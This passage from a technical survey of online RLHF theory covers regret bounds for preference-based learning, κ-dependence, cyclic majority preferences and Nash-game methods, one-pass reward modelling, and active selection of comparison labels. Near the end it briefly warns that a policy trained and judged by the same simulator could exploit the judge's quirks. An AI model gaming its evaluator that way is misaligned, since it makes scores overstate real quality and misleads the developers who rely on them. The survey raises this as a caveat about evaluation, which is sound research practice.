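DEPO doesn't remove κ from the theory. The confidence width c_t that makes the uncertainty estimate valid is proportional to the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope, and that inverse is again about 22,000 if gaps can reach 10. In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace this width with a constant divided by the median uncertainty of stored comparisons. This keeps the typical bonus stable from round to round, whereas in the theory the uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate.

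Their theory also treats a task as easier the better new comparisons cover every feature direction. Good coverage is harder to maintain late in training, when two good policies may produce similar responses and z is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong baselines, but because of the substitution for c_t, these results support the practical method more than its confidence bound.

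### Removing κ from the leading term

For general classes of reward functions, two algorithms from September 2026 remove κ from the term that grows with √T. Earlier work had done this for linear rewards and rewards described by a kernel. Both algorithms fit a reward function to the labels and keep every other function whose log-likelihood is close enough to the best. Their regret is measured without a KL penalty.

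GINOP is the algorithm by Ben Yahmed and colleagues that chooses both responses together. If r̂ is the fitted reward function, it shows the pair that maximises

r̂(y₁) + r̂(y₂) + ω(y₁, y₂),

where ω is the largest disagreement among plausible reward functions about the gap between y₁ and y₂. The chosen pair scores at least as high as the pair formed by the best response and y₁, and at least as high as the one formed by the best response and y₂. Adding these two inequalities shows that the average regret of the round is at most ω(y₁, y₂), provided the true reward function is among the plausible ones.

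SI-CDB comes from a different team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. It starts with the response a that has the highest fitted reward. It then chooses a challenger b and a plausible reward function r to maximise

2r(b) − r̂(b) − 2r(a).

Apart from a constant, this equals r̂(b) plus twice the amount by which b's true lead over a could exceed its estimated lead. A challenger therefore needs a high estimated reward, a very uncertain comparison with a, or some of both.

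The rules can choose different pairs from the same data. In the earlier example, B leads A and C by chance. With the same approximate uncertainties, GINOP scores the pair A and C at 1.91 and the pair B and A at 1.78, so it shows A and C. SI-CDB starts with B, the current favourite, and pairs it with A.

### The localised analysis

Both proofs use the fact that two good responses must have similar rewards. If the two responses in a round have an average regret of 0.5, their rewards differ by at most 1, and the slope σ′ is at least 0.197, close to its maximum of 0.25. The slope can be very small only in rounds with high regret. The proofs therefore use the slope at the pairs the learner shows, instead of the smallest slope for any possible pair.

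In GINOP's analysis, the rounds with small gaps contribute a term a that grows with √T and doesn't contain κ. The remaining error is at most b·√R(T), where b² is proportional to κ but grows only logarithmically with T for linear rewards. This gives

R(T) ≤ a + b·√R(T),

which implies that R(T) is at most of order a + b². The proof also needs a new eluder dimension, because versions that ignore the slope bring κ back. Ben Yahmed and colleagues count a new pair as a surprise only if σ′(gap) · (error)² is large, so a big error about a lopsided pair counts for little.

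SI-CDB's proof instead splits the rounds by the size of e₁ and e₂, the errors of r̂ and r in estimating the gap between the two responses. The coefficients in SI-CDB's formula keep the responses' combined shortfall to at most e₁ + 2e₂. If both errors are at most u, the combined shortfall is at most 3u and the true and estimated gaps are each at most 4u. With u = 0.25, neither gap exceeds 1. The other rounds may involve saturated comparisons, but the proof bounds their number by a quantity that depends on κ and, for linear rewards, only logarithmically on T.

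This argument depends on counting the regret of both responses. If a is excellent and b is terrible, a learner judged only on a has no regret, yet the label is almost certain in advance, so the learner gains little information from it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that controlling both responses helps the learner even if only the first one matters to the developer.

For linear rewards between −S and S, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bounds are

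- d·√T + κ·d³ for GINOP;
- d·√(S·T) + κ²·d²·S² for SI-CDB.

The leading term of GINOP's regret bound matches the d√T lower bound, so in the long run comparisons are about as useful as numerical rewards, even though each comparison contains only one bit.

### How long κ still matters

A bound's long-run behavior may appear only after a very large number of rounds. If we ignore constants, √T exceeds κ = 22,000 only after roughly 480 million rounds. Including the number of features, d, raises this threshold, because d·√T exceeds κ·d³ only when T is greater than κ²·d⁴, or about five trillion rounds for d = 10. For comparison, Asghari and colleagues' training runs used 200,000 prompts.

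The new bound can still improve on the old one much earlier. The table uses d = 10 and rewards between −5 and 5, and again omits constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | Older bound, κ·d·√T | GINOP, d·√T + κ·d³ | Worst possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 220 million | 22 million | 10 million |
| 100 million | 2.2 billion | 22 million | 1 billion |
| 10 billion | 22 billion | 23 million | 100 billion |

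GINOP's bound falls below the worst possible regret after about 2.2 million rounds, compared with about 485 million for the older bound. Over this whole range, nearly all of GINOP's bound comes from its lower-order term. SI-CDB's lower-order term is about 1.2 trillion here, and its bound falls below the worst possible regret only after about 60 billion rounds. The κ² factor comes from the threshold u that the proof uses for linear rewards, so a better analysis might reduce it.

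Simulations show an advantage much sooner than the theory can explain. Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran GINOP for 2,000 rounds with 30 responses and averaged the results over 20 trials. With linear rewards, it had lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB. It also beat two methods based on neural networks and two of three kernel methods. The third kernel method, whose bound also has no κ in the leading term, performed about as well as GINOP.

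Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute these results to GINOP's milder dependence on κ. But in the linear experiment with ten features, κ can be as large as 57, which makes κ·d³ about 57,000, while the worst possible regret over 2,000 rounds is 8,000. The bound therefore doesn't predict the observed advantage. A more direct explanation is that several older algorithms explore too much because they use κ to set the size of their exploration bonuses.

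Neither algorithm has been shown to work on a language model. SI-CDB's guarantee assumes that the learner can search exactly over responses and plausible reward functions in every round, and Zhang and colleagues suggest approximating this search with gradient steps. How to run GINOP efficiently with general reward classes is also an open problem.

SE-POPO's guarantee has no exponential term, which suggests that finding a good final policy doesn't always require preference data in proportion to κ. Its theorem doesn't bound average regret during training, though, so it doesn't show that a deployed product could avoid that dependence on κ while serving users.

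## Handling preferences that no single score explains

Almost all the bounds so far assume that one hidden reward explains every comparison. The response with the highest reward then beats all the others, so regret can be measured against it. But when users disagree, majority preferences can form a cycle, so that no response beats all the others.

### How a majority can contradict itself

Suppose three groups of users ask the same question, and the model can give three answers. A is brief, B works through an example and C cites sources. (These replace the A, B and C of the earlier running example.)

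| Group | Share of users | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A, B, C |
| 2 | 35% | B, C, A |
| 3 | 25% | C, A, B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B in 65% of comparisons. B beats C in 75% and C beats A in 60%. Every group has a consistent ranking, yet the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can represent these majority preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Individuals can also be inconsistent in this way. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites work on intransitive preferences from as early as 1954.

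A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to these labels, but the result depends on which pairs the learner has shown.

| Pairs compared | Highest fitted reward | Prediction for the missing pair | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A | A beats C 85% of the time | 40% |
| B–C and C–A | B | B beats A 82% of the time | 35% |
| C–A and A–B | C | C beats B 74% of the time | 25% |

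An online learner chooses which pairs of responses to compare, so its early choices can determine which response it later ranks highest. Collecting more labels on the same pairs only increases its confidence in that ranking.

### Three kinds of winner

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats each of the others more than half the time. The example has none.

A Borda winner has the highest average win rate against the other responses. The averages are 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C, so B wins, even though A beats it 65% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair also puts B first. The Borda winner depends on the list of candidates, so removing C makes A the winner.

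A von Neumann winner is a policy that wins at least half the time against every response, and therefore against every other policy. In the example, it produces A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so B, the Borda winner, gets the lowest probability. Against A, it wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5 of comparisons, and it also wins exactly half against B and C.

A von Neumann winner always exists when the list of responses is finite. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner produces it every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a single response has the highest reward, all three definitions select it.

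### A game with a KL penalty

To include the KL penalty, researchers define a game between two policies:

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − (1/η) · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + (1/η) · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

One player chooses π₁ to make J large, and the other chooses π₂ to make it small. Each wants to win comparisons without moving far from the reference policy. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. This game has one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π_eq:

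π_eq(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(η · P(y beats π_eq)) / Z(x).

This resembles the formula for the reward-based optimum π_opt, with the win rate against π_eq in place of the reward. But π_eq appears on both sides of the equation, so the developer has to solve for it. With a uniform reference policy, the solutions for the example are as follows.

| η | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
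|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Regret in this setting is the total loss to the strongest opponent. In one round, the loss of policy π is

1/2 − (the smallest J(π, π₂) for any opponent π₂).

Without a penalty, a policy that always produces A loses 0.10 per round, because C beats it 60% of the time. Always producing B loses 0.15, and always producing C loses 0.25. A learner that settles on any single response therefore accumulates regret of at least 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Choosing uniformly at random loses only 0.033 per round, and the von Neumann winner loses nothing.

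A strong penalty makes these losses much smaller. At η = 1, the uniform reference policy loses about 0.0006 per round, so low penalised regret is again weak evidence of learning if the target is close to the starting point.

### Learning the game online

A learner has to estimate the win probabilities from labels. According to Wu and colleagues, Ye and colleagues (2024) applied optimism to this problem. Their learner draws one response from the equilibrium of the estimated game and the other from an enhancer policy, like the one Xiong and colleagues use for rewards. The result implies regret of order √T.

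Wu and colleagues improved the rate to log T by extending greedy sampling to general preferences. Their algorithm works as it does with rewards, but it fits a preference model and draws the first response from the equilibrium of the fitted game. The KL penalty again keeps every possible equilibrium or best reply within a fixed factor of the reference policy. The algorithm draws the second response from the reference policy, so that response provides some data about even the strongest opponent, which might favour responses that the learner has rarely tried.

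As with rewards, the bound from this argument grows exponentially with η. Wu and colleagues give the factor as e^η, and Lee and colleagues as e^(9η), which is about 8,100 at η = 1 and 66 million at η = 2. In a small simulation, greedy sampling again had slightly higher regret than optimism, but regret grew at a similar rate for both. The simulation doesn't test Ye and colleagues' algorithm directly, because Wu and colleagues found the original enhancer too difficult to compute and replaced it with a tournament among several sampled responses.

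### Penalties other than KL

Lee and colleagues ask whether fast rates depend on the KL penalty. They use a generalised bilinear model, in which

P(a beats b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)).

Here φ(a) and φ(b) are vectors of each response's d features, and Θ is an unknown matrix. Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping a and b reverses the sign of the result and the two win probabilities sum to one. If A, B and C each have a separate feature, the entries of Θ are the log-odds of the three contests: 0.62 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. The model can therefore represent the cycle exactly.

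For any strongly convex penalty, the loss of the estimated equilibrium is provably at most proportional to the squared error in Θ. The proof uses a curvature argument similar to the one for rewards, with an extra step to handle the unknown opponent. Because of skew-symmetry, the estimation errors cancel on average when a policy plays against itself. The remaining error depends on how far the strongest opponent is from the learner's policy, and the penalty limits that distance.

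Lee and colleagues then analyse greedy sampling with a different second response. They assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction in feature space. The number C measures how well it covers the least-covered direction. Up to constants, and using κ as before, regret is at most the smaller of

- κ · η · d⁴ · (log T)² / C;
- d² · √(κT/C) · log T.

The dependence on e^η is gone, and the second bound still holds when the penalty is very weak. The drawback is the coverage assumption. C can't exceed 1/d and can be much smaller if some features rarely vary. Lee and colleagues argue that developers can get varied responses by sampling from several models or at different temperatures. But variety in wording doesn't guarantee variety in the features that determine preferences. As with the earlier greedy algorithm, regret also doesn't include the second response,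 which here comes from the exploration policy.

The bounds are informative only for long runs. Even without its constants and logarithm, the second bound takes about 1.6 million rounds to fall below the worst possible loss of 1/2 per round. This assumes d = 10, the best possible coverage (C = 0.1) and the smallest possible κ (4).

A second algorithm explores first, then fits a low-rank Θ and commits to the resulting equilibrium. Its regret is of order κ · √(ηrT)/C², where Θ has rank at most 2r. This bound has no separate power of d, which helps when there are many features but only a few matter. The theorem requires T to be at least of order κ² · d · r/C⁴, or 1.6 million for the same values with r = 1.

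### When iterative training gets stuck

All of these algorithms solve an estimated game, most of them in every round, which is impractical for a language model. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), a method from 2025, avoids this. It draws two responses from the current policy, collects a preference label, and updates the policy to raise the probability of responses that beat the current policy. Each update also pulls the policy slightly towards the reference policy.

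Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that INPO can need exponentially many rounds when the penalty is weak. In their example, *a* always beats *b*, *b* always beats *c*, and *a* and *c* tie. The reference policy produces *a* and *c* with probability e^(−η/4) each and *b* the rest of the time.

1. Both responses are almost certainly b, so the label carries no information.
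2. Every policy fits such data equally well, and the proof lets the learner keep the reference policy.
3. The next round therefore has the same small chance of producing a or c.

With 64 pairs per round, there is at least a 95% probability that the policy doesn't change for about 50 rounds at η = 50, or about 14 million at η = 100. During those rounds, an opponent that always produces the response a wins nearly every comparison and incurs a penalty of only 1/4, so the learner loses about 1/4 per round.

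The example doesn't contain a full cycle. Like online DPO, INPO fails because it can't learn about a response it doesn't produce. A more general preference model doesn't solve that problem.

### Two additions to the update

Nan and colleagues propose Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), which adds two mechanisms.

The first is a term that rewards the new policy for giving high probability to the previous policy's responses. It keeps successive policies close and makes the updates more stable. XPO adds a similar-looking term with the opposite sign, to push the policy away from the reference policy's responses.

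The second is a separate explorer policy. ENPO trains it to produce responses on which the current policy and some alternative policy disagree strongly, in ways that past pairs do little to rule out. ENPO pairs these responses with ones from an earlier version of the main policy. In the example, comparing b with itself gives no information about a or c, so an explorer scores highly for producing either.

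ENPO's regret is of order √T, without a factor exponential in η, under assumptions about the policy class. The class has to contain the result of each ideal update, at least until the policy is close to equilibrium. The theorem also requires the algorithm to compare every stored response in round t with t new responses from the current policy, which takes t²(t + 1) labels. A run of 100 rounds needs about 26 million labels. Halving the average loss takes four times as many rounds but about 256 times as many labels. Nan and colleagues didn't try to minimise the number of labels, but they say better sampling could reduce it.

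A variant called BENPO has logarithmic regret without the exponential factor, but it returns to fitting a preference model and solving a game. The table leaves out logarithmic factors except where they are the main term. In every row except the bilinear one, d is the eluder dimension.

| Method | Regret | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism with an enhancer (Ye and colleagues) | √T | Solving a game and searching for an uncertain policy |
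| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | e^η · d · log T | Solving a game; KL penalty |
| Greedy sampling, bilinear model (Lee and colleagues) | κ · η · d⁴ · (log T)²/C | Solving a game; feature coverage |
| ENPO (Nan and colleagues) | √T, with no factor exponential in η | About T⁴/4 labels; a search for the explorer |
| BENPO (Nan and colleagues) | η · d · log T | Solving a game and searching over all responses |

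### Experiments with Llama 3

For language models, Nan and colleagues use a simplified version of ENPO called DENPO. Its explorer favours responses whose probability rose most in the latest update. This takes much less computation than searching for poorly tested disagreements, but ENPO's guarantee doesn't cover DENPO.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations, with 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts in each, and tried four step sizes for both INPO and DENPO. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the initial model. Arena-Hard is a 500-prompt test. The two AlpacaEval 2 columns use different language models as judges.

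| Model | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 34.8% | 28.6% | 6.64 | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 40.8% | 6.91 | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step | 53.7% | 45.8% | 6.99 | 50.8% |
| DENPO, default step | 52.0% | 44.3% | 6.93 | 50.7% |
| INPO, step 8 times larger | 30.2% | 26.8% | 5.38 | 17.7% |
| DENPO, step 8 times larger | 58.3% | 47.9% | 7.04 | 55.1% |

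At the default step size, DENPO scored slightly below INPO on all four measures. It did better than INPO with larger steps, as INPO's scores fell. With the largest step, INPO scored below the initial model on all four measures, but those runs also used a KL penalty a quarter as strong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size. The best version of DENPO beat the best version of INPO by 2 to 5 percentage points on the three win rates and by 0.05 on MT-Bench.

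DENPO used about 16 GPU-hours per iteration, compared with 7 for INPO. To compare them at similar compute, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for six iterations, which brought the two methods' total GPU-hours within about 4% of each other. INPO's score with the GPT-4o mini judge then fell to 45.6%, compared with 57.9% for DENPO. The best INPO checkpoint from that run scored 54.0%.

These results suggest that DENPO's changes stabilise training, but they don't show that it handles cyclic preferences better. The training labels came from a reward model that gives each response a single score, and such labels can't form a majority cycle. INPO's lead over XPO must therefore also come from something other than handling cyclic preferences, such as differences in the update or in how each method selects pairs.

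### Choosing between a reward and a game

A reward model assigns one number to each response, whereas a general preference model assigns one to each pair of responses. For 1,000 responses to a prompt, the reward model requires 1,000 numbers and the preference model about 500,000, unless features reduce the count. The optimal policy for a reward also has an explicit formula, and the developer can inspect the scores. If preference cycles are rare or weak, these advantages probably outweigh the errors from reducing preferences to a single score.

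The game doesn't require a consistent ranking, but its target is a policy that is hard to beat, which may not be what users need. In the example, the von Neumann winner gives group 2 its least favourite answer half the time. Across all users, 34.5% get their last choice, compared with 25% if the model always produces B. If 51% of users slightly prefer one answer while 49% find it useless, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that answer, because the labels don't record how strong each preference is.

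Random choice between answers doesn't fully represent disagreement either. Nan and colleagues cite a result by Shi and colleagues (2025) that no smooth, learnable payoff based on pairwise preferences can generally guarantee an equilibrium that matches a target distribution of human preferences. This holds even under the Bradley–Terry model. If the developer can tell which group a user belongs to, it is better to include the group in the prompt. Each group in the example has a consistent ranking, so the cycle disappears and every user can get their first choice.

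Before adopting the game, a developer can test whether a reward model is adequate by taking sets of three responses and collecting labels for all three pairs in each set. The developer fits rewards to two of the pairs and uses them to predict the third. In the example, the prediction would be that A is preferred to C 85% of the time, while the observed rate would be 40%. About 20 comparisons would usually reveal an error that large.

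## Updating the model as labels arrive

Most of the algorithms described so far begin each round by fitting a reward or preference model to every label collected since the start of the run. The regret bounds account for labels and losses but not for the computation this fitting takes, which grows as labels accumulate.

### What refitting costs

Finding the maximum-likelihood fit takes repeated gradient steps, and each step goes through every stored label. Li, Qian and colleagues estimate in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025), a revised version of their pipeline paper, that round t needs about log t steps for an accurate enough fit. Computation in round t is therefore of order t · log t, and storage grows in proportion to t. Over 200,000 rounds with one label each, even a single step per round would process each label 100,000 times on average.

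*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) gives a typical example, preference-based policy optimisation (PbPO). After every label, the learner finds all the reward functions that fit the whole history almost as well as the best one. It then picks the policy that improves most on the previous one under the least favourable of these functions. Jia proves a regret bound of order κ·d·√T and a lower bound of order d√T. This regret covers only the main policy, although one response in each comparison comes from a separate exploratory policy. In the practical version, the learner collects a batch of labels between updates. Batches of 64 would cut the 20 billion to about 310 million.

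The theory for linear rewards also allows much less frequent updates. In the analysis of MaxInP, the determinant of V measures how much evidence the comparisons have provided, and after T rounds it is at most (4T/d)^d. Under a rule that bandit theorists call rare switching, the learner refits only when the determinant has doubled since the last refit. It therefore refits at most about d · log₂(4T/d) times, or 163 times in 200,000 rounds for d = 10. Between refits, its uncertainty estimates are too high by a factor of at most √2, so the regret bound grows by no more than that factor.

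Xiong and colleagues' result for large batches requires a similar number of rounds, about d · log T. But these numbers grow with the number of features, d. With d = 4,096, typical of the last layer of a language model, the limit on refits in 200,000 rounds is about 31,000.

### One-pass reward modelling

Li and colleagues instead reduce the computation needed for each update. Their learner uses each label once and can then delete it. It keeps the current reward weights θ and a d × d matrix M, which records how strongly earlier labels constrain θ in each direction. M starts as λ times the identity matrix.

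For a comparison with feature difference z, let y be 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. The learner

1. computes the prediction error e = σ(θ · z) − y and the slope s = σ′(θ · z);
2. forms a temporary matrix M̃ = M + γ·s·zzᵀ, where γ is the step size;
3. replaces θ with θ − γ·e·M̃⁻¹z;
4. moves θ back to the nearest permitted point, as measured by M̃, if it is now longer than the assumed maximum;
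5. recomputes the slope s at the new θ and adds s·zzᵀ to M.

Suppose A has won 73 of 100 comparisons with B, so the estimated reward gap is 0.995. Each comparison contributes about 0.197 to M, for a total of 19.7. If B wins the next comparison, the error is 0.73 and M rises to 19.9. With γ = 1, the estimate falls by 0.73/19.9, to 0.958. Refitting to all 101 labels gives ln(73/28), which is also 0.958.

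The two results agree because the total log-loss on past labels is close to quadratic near its minimum, so θ and M describe it well. Faury and colleagues used this fact in 2022 for a method that needs only the newest label, but their method still takes about log t steps in round t. Li and colleagues also replace the newest label's loss with a quadratic approximation, which gives the explicit formula in step 3. The time and storage per round then stay constant.

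The memory and computation needed for each update still depend on the number of features. With d = 4,096 features, the matrix M has about 17 million entries, and inverting it from scratch takes on the order of 69 billion operations. Updating the existing inverse exactly when a comparison is added reduces this to about 17 million operations, but Li and colleagues consider even that too much computation for large models.

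Deleting the labels also works only if the features never change. If the developer later retrains the layers that produce them, M will still describe directions in the old feature space, and the developer can't rebuild it without the labels. Li and colleagues leave the case of changing features to future work.

### A smaller factor of κ

The deployment bound for this method, d√(κT), has √κ where the older bound for linear rewards has κ. The improvement comes from M, which weights each comparison by the slope σ′. The matrix V in MaxInP gives a close comparison and a lopsided one equal weight if their feature differences are the same. The confidence region has a radius of about √d when measured with M, with no factor of κ. Since σ′ is at least 1/κ, converting back to V adds only a factor of √κ.

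For d = 10 and rewards between −5 and 5, √κ is about 148. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the worst possible regret after about 22,000 rounds, compared with 2.2 million for GINOP's bound and 485 million for the older one. The leading term of GINOP's bound doesn't contain κ, but its κ·d³ term keeps it larger than this bound until about 220 million rounds.

However, the omitted constants are large. In the proof, λ is about 3,100 for ten features, even if the features and weights have length at most 1. By comparison, one label adds at most 1 to M in any direction. With the proof's step size, the first label moves the estimate by less than 0.001. A developer would probably choose a much smaller λ and give up the guarantee.

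### Tests of the one-pass method

For language models, Li and colleagues solve for the step without storing M, using the curvature of the latest loss plus a damping term that grows during the run. The damping makes later steps smaller, but it applies equally in every direction, so it can't record that earlier labels gave much more information about one feature than another.

The practical version also replaces the uncertainty measure used to choose pairs. The theoretical version picks the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain, while the practical one samples several responses and compares the one with the highest estimated reward to the one with the lowest. These two responses may have very different features, but theirs is also the comparison whose result the reward model can predict most confidently, and such lopsided comparisons tend to be uninformative.

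In one experiment, each method could select 6,400 labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons and the training time.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Llama 3 8B: time | Qwen2.5 7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, random pairs | 69.5% | 4,876 s | 67.4% | 4,653 s |
| Standard training, selected pairs | 69.8% | 4,982 s | 67.3% | 4,701 s |
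| One-pass, random pairs | 69.0% | 1,456 s | 66.8% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass, selected pairs | 70.4% | 1,489 s | 67.1% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass method was more than three times as fast. Differences in accuracy were small, with reported variation of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. On Qwen, the standard method with random pairs did best. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the speedup than for learning more from each label.

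A third experiment simulated deployment by splitting the data into 20 parts and processing them in order. The learner paired its highest-scoring response with another ranked near the top. This gave a higher cumulative reward than showing random pairs, the top two responses, or the best and the worst. The theory of regret requires tracking rewards during the run, as this experiment did, but most experiments with language models report only how good the final model is.

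### How often to update a language model

Asghari and colleagues update the whole network, not just a linear layer, so they can't summarize past labels exactly. They compare offline, periodic and online regimes with the same initial model and simulated rater to show how much the schedule matters.

Periodic training restarts every 400 batches and reuses all earlier data, so over a full run of 200,000 labels it processes 14,325 batches in reward-model training, about 4.6 times as many as offline training. Restarting after every batch would take more than 1,500 times as many as offline. But the long interval means the initial policy writes the responses for the first 25,600 labels, so up to that point periodic training collects the same kind of data as offline training.

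In the online regime, each update has four steps:

1. The policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the simulated rater compares two of them chosen at random.
2. The learner takes one gradient step on the reward model to make the 64 observed choices more likely.
3. It takes a policy step using two pairs per prompt, namely the labelled pair and the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.
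4. It generates 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and takes another policy step, this time without new labels. It pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest.

For every 64 labels, the learner generates 2,048 responses and trains the policy on 256 pairs, each in both orders. The labels affect the policy only through the reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, as DPO does, but this was only somewhat better than offline training and was not competitive with their online method.

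### The update and the nudge

For a pair y and y′, the policy moves in the direction

(P(y beats y′) − ½ + ε) · ∇log π(y | x) − (1/η) · ∇KL(π_avg ‖ π).

P is the reward model's prediction, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and π_avg is the policy whose parameters are a moving average of recent ones. The KL divergence is a sum over the response's tokens. If the reward model gives y an 80% chance of beating y′, the first bracket is 0.3 + ε for y and, with the order reversed, −0.3 + ε for y′. The update therefore makes y more likely and y′ less likely.

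Without the small positive ε that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, performance improves for a while and then collapses. A developer can return to a version from before the collapse or delay it with a lower learning rate, but both gave worse results than adding ε.

The evidence for the nudge is experimental, and why it works is unclear. If training used ordinary random draws from the policy, adding the same constant to every signal would not change the average update, because the gradients of log π average to zero. But the learner chooses each token from the five most probable and then selects responses by their scores, so the nudge may help by pulling the policy towards text to which it already assigns high probability. Without the nudge, the update lowers the probability of losing responses as strongly as it raises that of winning ones, and the probability taken from a losing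 response can go to text that no one has evaluated.

### Selecting pairs by disagreement

The fourth regime, information-directed exploration, keeps the online updates but no longer chooses response pairs at random. It requires a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues add 100 small pairs of networks to the main reward model. One network in each pair has fixed random weights, while the other learns from the labels. Adding each pair's outputs to the main estimate gives 100 alternative reward estimates, which tend to agree where the labels determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. The added networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

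For each prompt, the learner computes the win probability for all 120 pairs of the 16 responses under each of the 100 estimates. It sends the rater the pair whose win probability varies most across the estimates. If half the estimates give one response a 10% chance of winning and half give it 90%, the variance is 0.16. If they all give it 50%, the variance is zero. The label would still be unpredictable, but it would provide no evidence for one estimate over another.

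Using probabilities instead of rewards also avoids saturated comparisons. If the estimates are evenly split between reward gaps of −1 and 1, the variance of the win probability is 0.053. If they are evenly split between gaps of 5 and 7, the variance of the reward gap is the same, but the variance of the win probability is more than 6,000 times smaller.

One prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about getting water from food. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing between the first two would show at most a preference about wording.

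### Ten times fewer labels

Asghari and colleagues measured the win rate against the initial model on 1,000 held-out prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline training with 200,000 labels. Periodic and online training also did much better than offline training. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times, using a much narrower range of prompts.

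The tenfold gain is in label efficiency, not computing, and it is for the whole method, including the frequent updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs. Generating 32 responses for every label makes sense if human labels cost much more than computation.

The paper's other prominent figure, a 1,000-fold gain at one million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fit the curve

win rate after n labels = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

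separately to each method, and estimate that offline training would need a billion labels to match one million online. That is 5,000 times as many as in any of the offline runs. Under these curves, the gain grows like n^(c − 1), where c is the ratio of the two values of b. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold gain at one million imply that c is about 2.2. If it were 2, the gain at one million would be 500, and if it were 1.8, about 230.

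The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levelled off before that, no number of labels would let it catch up, and a ratio of label counts would be meaningless. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues that found only small improvements from adding much more preference data to current RLHF methods.

The simulator that stands in for people follows the Bradley–Terry model, which the learner also fits. Its preferences never change, and it doesn't model disagreement between raters. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the simulator is much larger than Gemma, its choices are complex enough that the results will probably carry over to people. This argument addresses the complexity of the preferences, but not their stability or consistency.

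The same simulator also judges the final models. A policy that learns to exploit its quirks would get a higher win rate, and a faster learner might exploit them sooner. An independent judge, or a sample of human comparisons, would help separate such exploitation from real improvement. Asghari and colleagues say they don't aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results, so replication would be difficult.

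The win-rate curves come close to measuring regret. If the fitted curve held throughout a run, the total shortfall from a 100% win rate would grow like T^(1 − b) for b below 1, so b = ½ would give √T growth. But in these tests the policy always produces its most probable token, while during training it samples responses and sends the rater the pair with the most disputed outcome. The curves don't measure the quality of those pairs, which would matter in a product that used the same rule.

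### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Information-directed exploration chooses which pair to label but still requests a label for every prompt. A learner can use fewer labels by skipping some requests. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, bound both regret and the number of labels. They note that InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, used only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback.

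Their setting is the multi-step one, in which a label compares two whole trajectories. In each round, the learner

1. fits reward weights to the labels so far and adds random noise to encourage exploration;
2. computes a new policy from the noisy weights and runs it alongside the previous round's policy;
3. draws pairs of reward functions from a normal distribution around the fitted weights and computes how much they disagree, on average, about the reward gap between the two trajectories;
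4. requests a label only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold u.

With linear rewards, the average disagreement is about 1.13 · ρ · w(z), where w(z) is MaxInP's measure of uncertainty and ρ is now the scale of the random noise. After n comparisons of one pair, w is 1/√n, so with ρ = 1 and a threshold of u = 0.1, the learner stops requesting labels for that pair after about 127 comparisons. Halving the threshold raises the number to about 509.

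The same relationship determines the trade-off between regret and labels over T rounds. Skipping a label when the uncertainty is at most u adds regret of order u to that round, while reducing the uncertainty to u takes a number of labels proportional to 1/u². If u = T^(−β) for some β between 0 and ½, total regret is of order T^(1 − β) and the number of labels is of order T^(2β). The table shows these rates for one million rounds, omitting all other factors.

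| β | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

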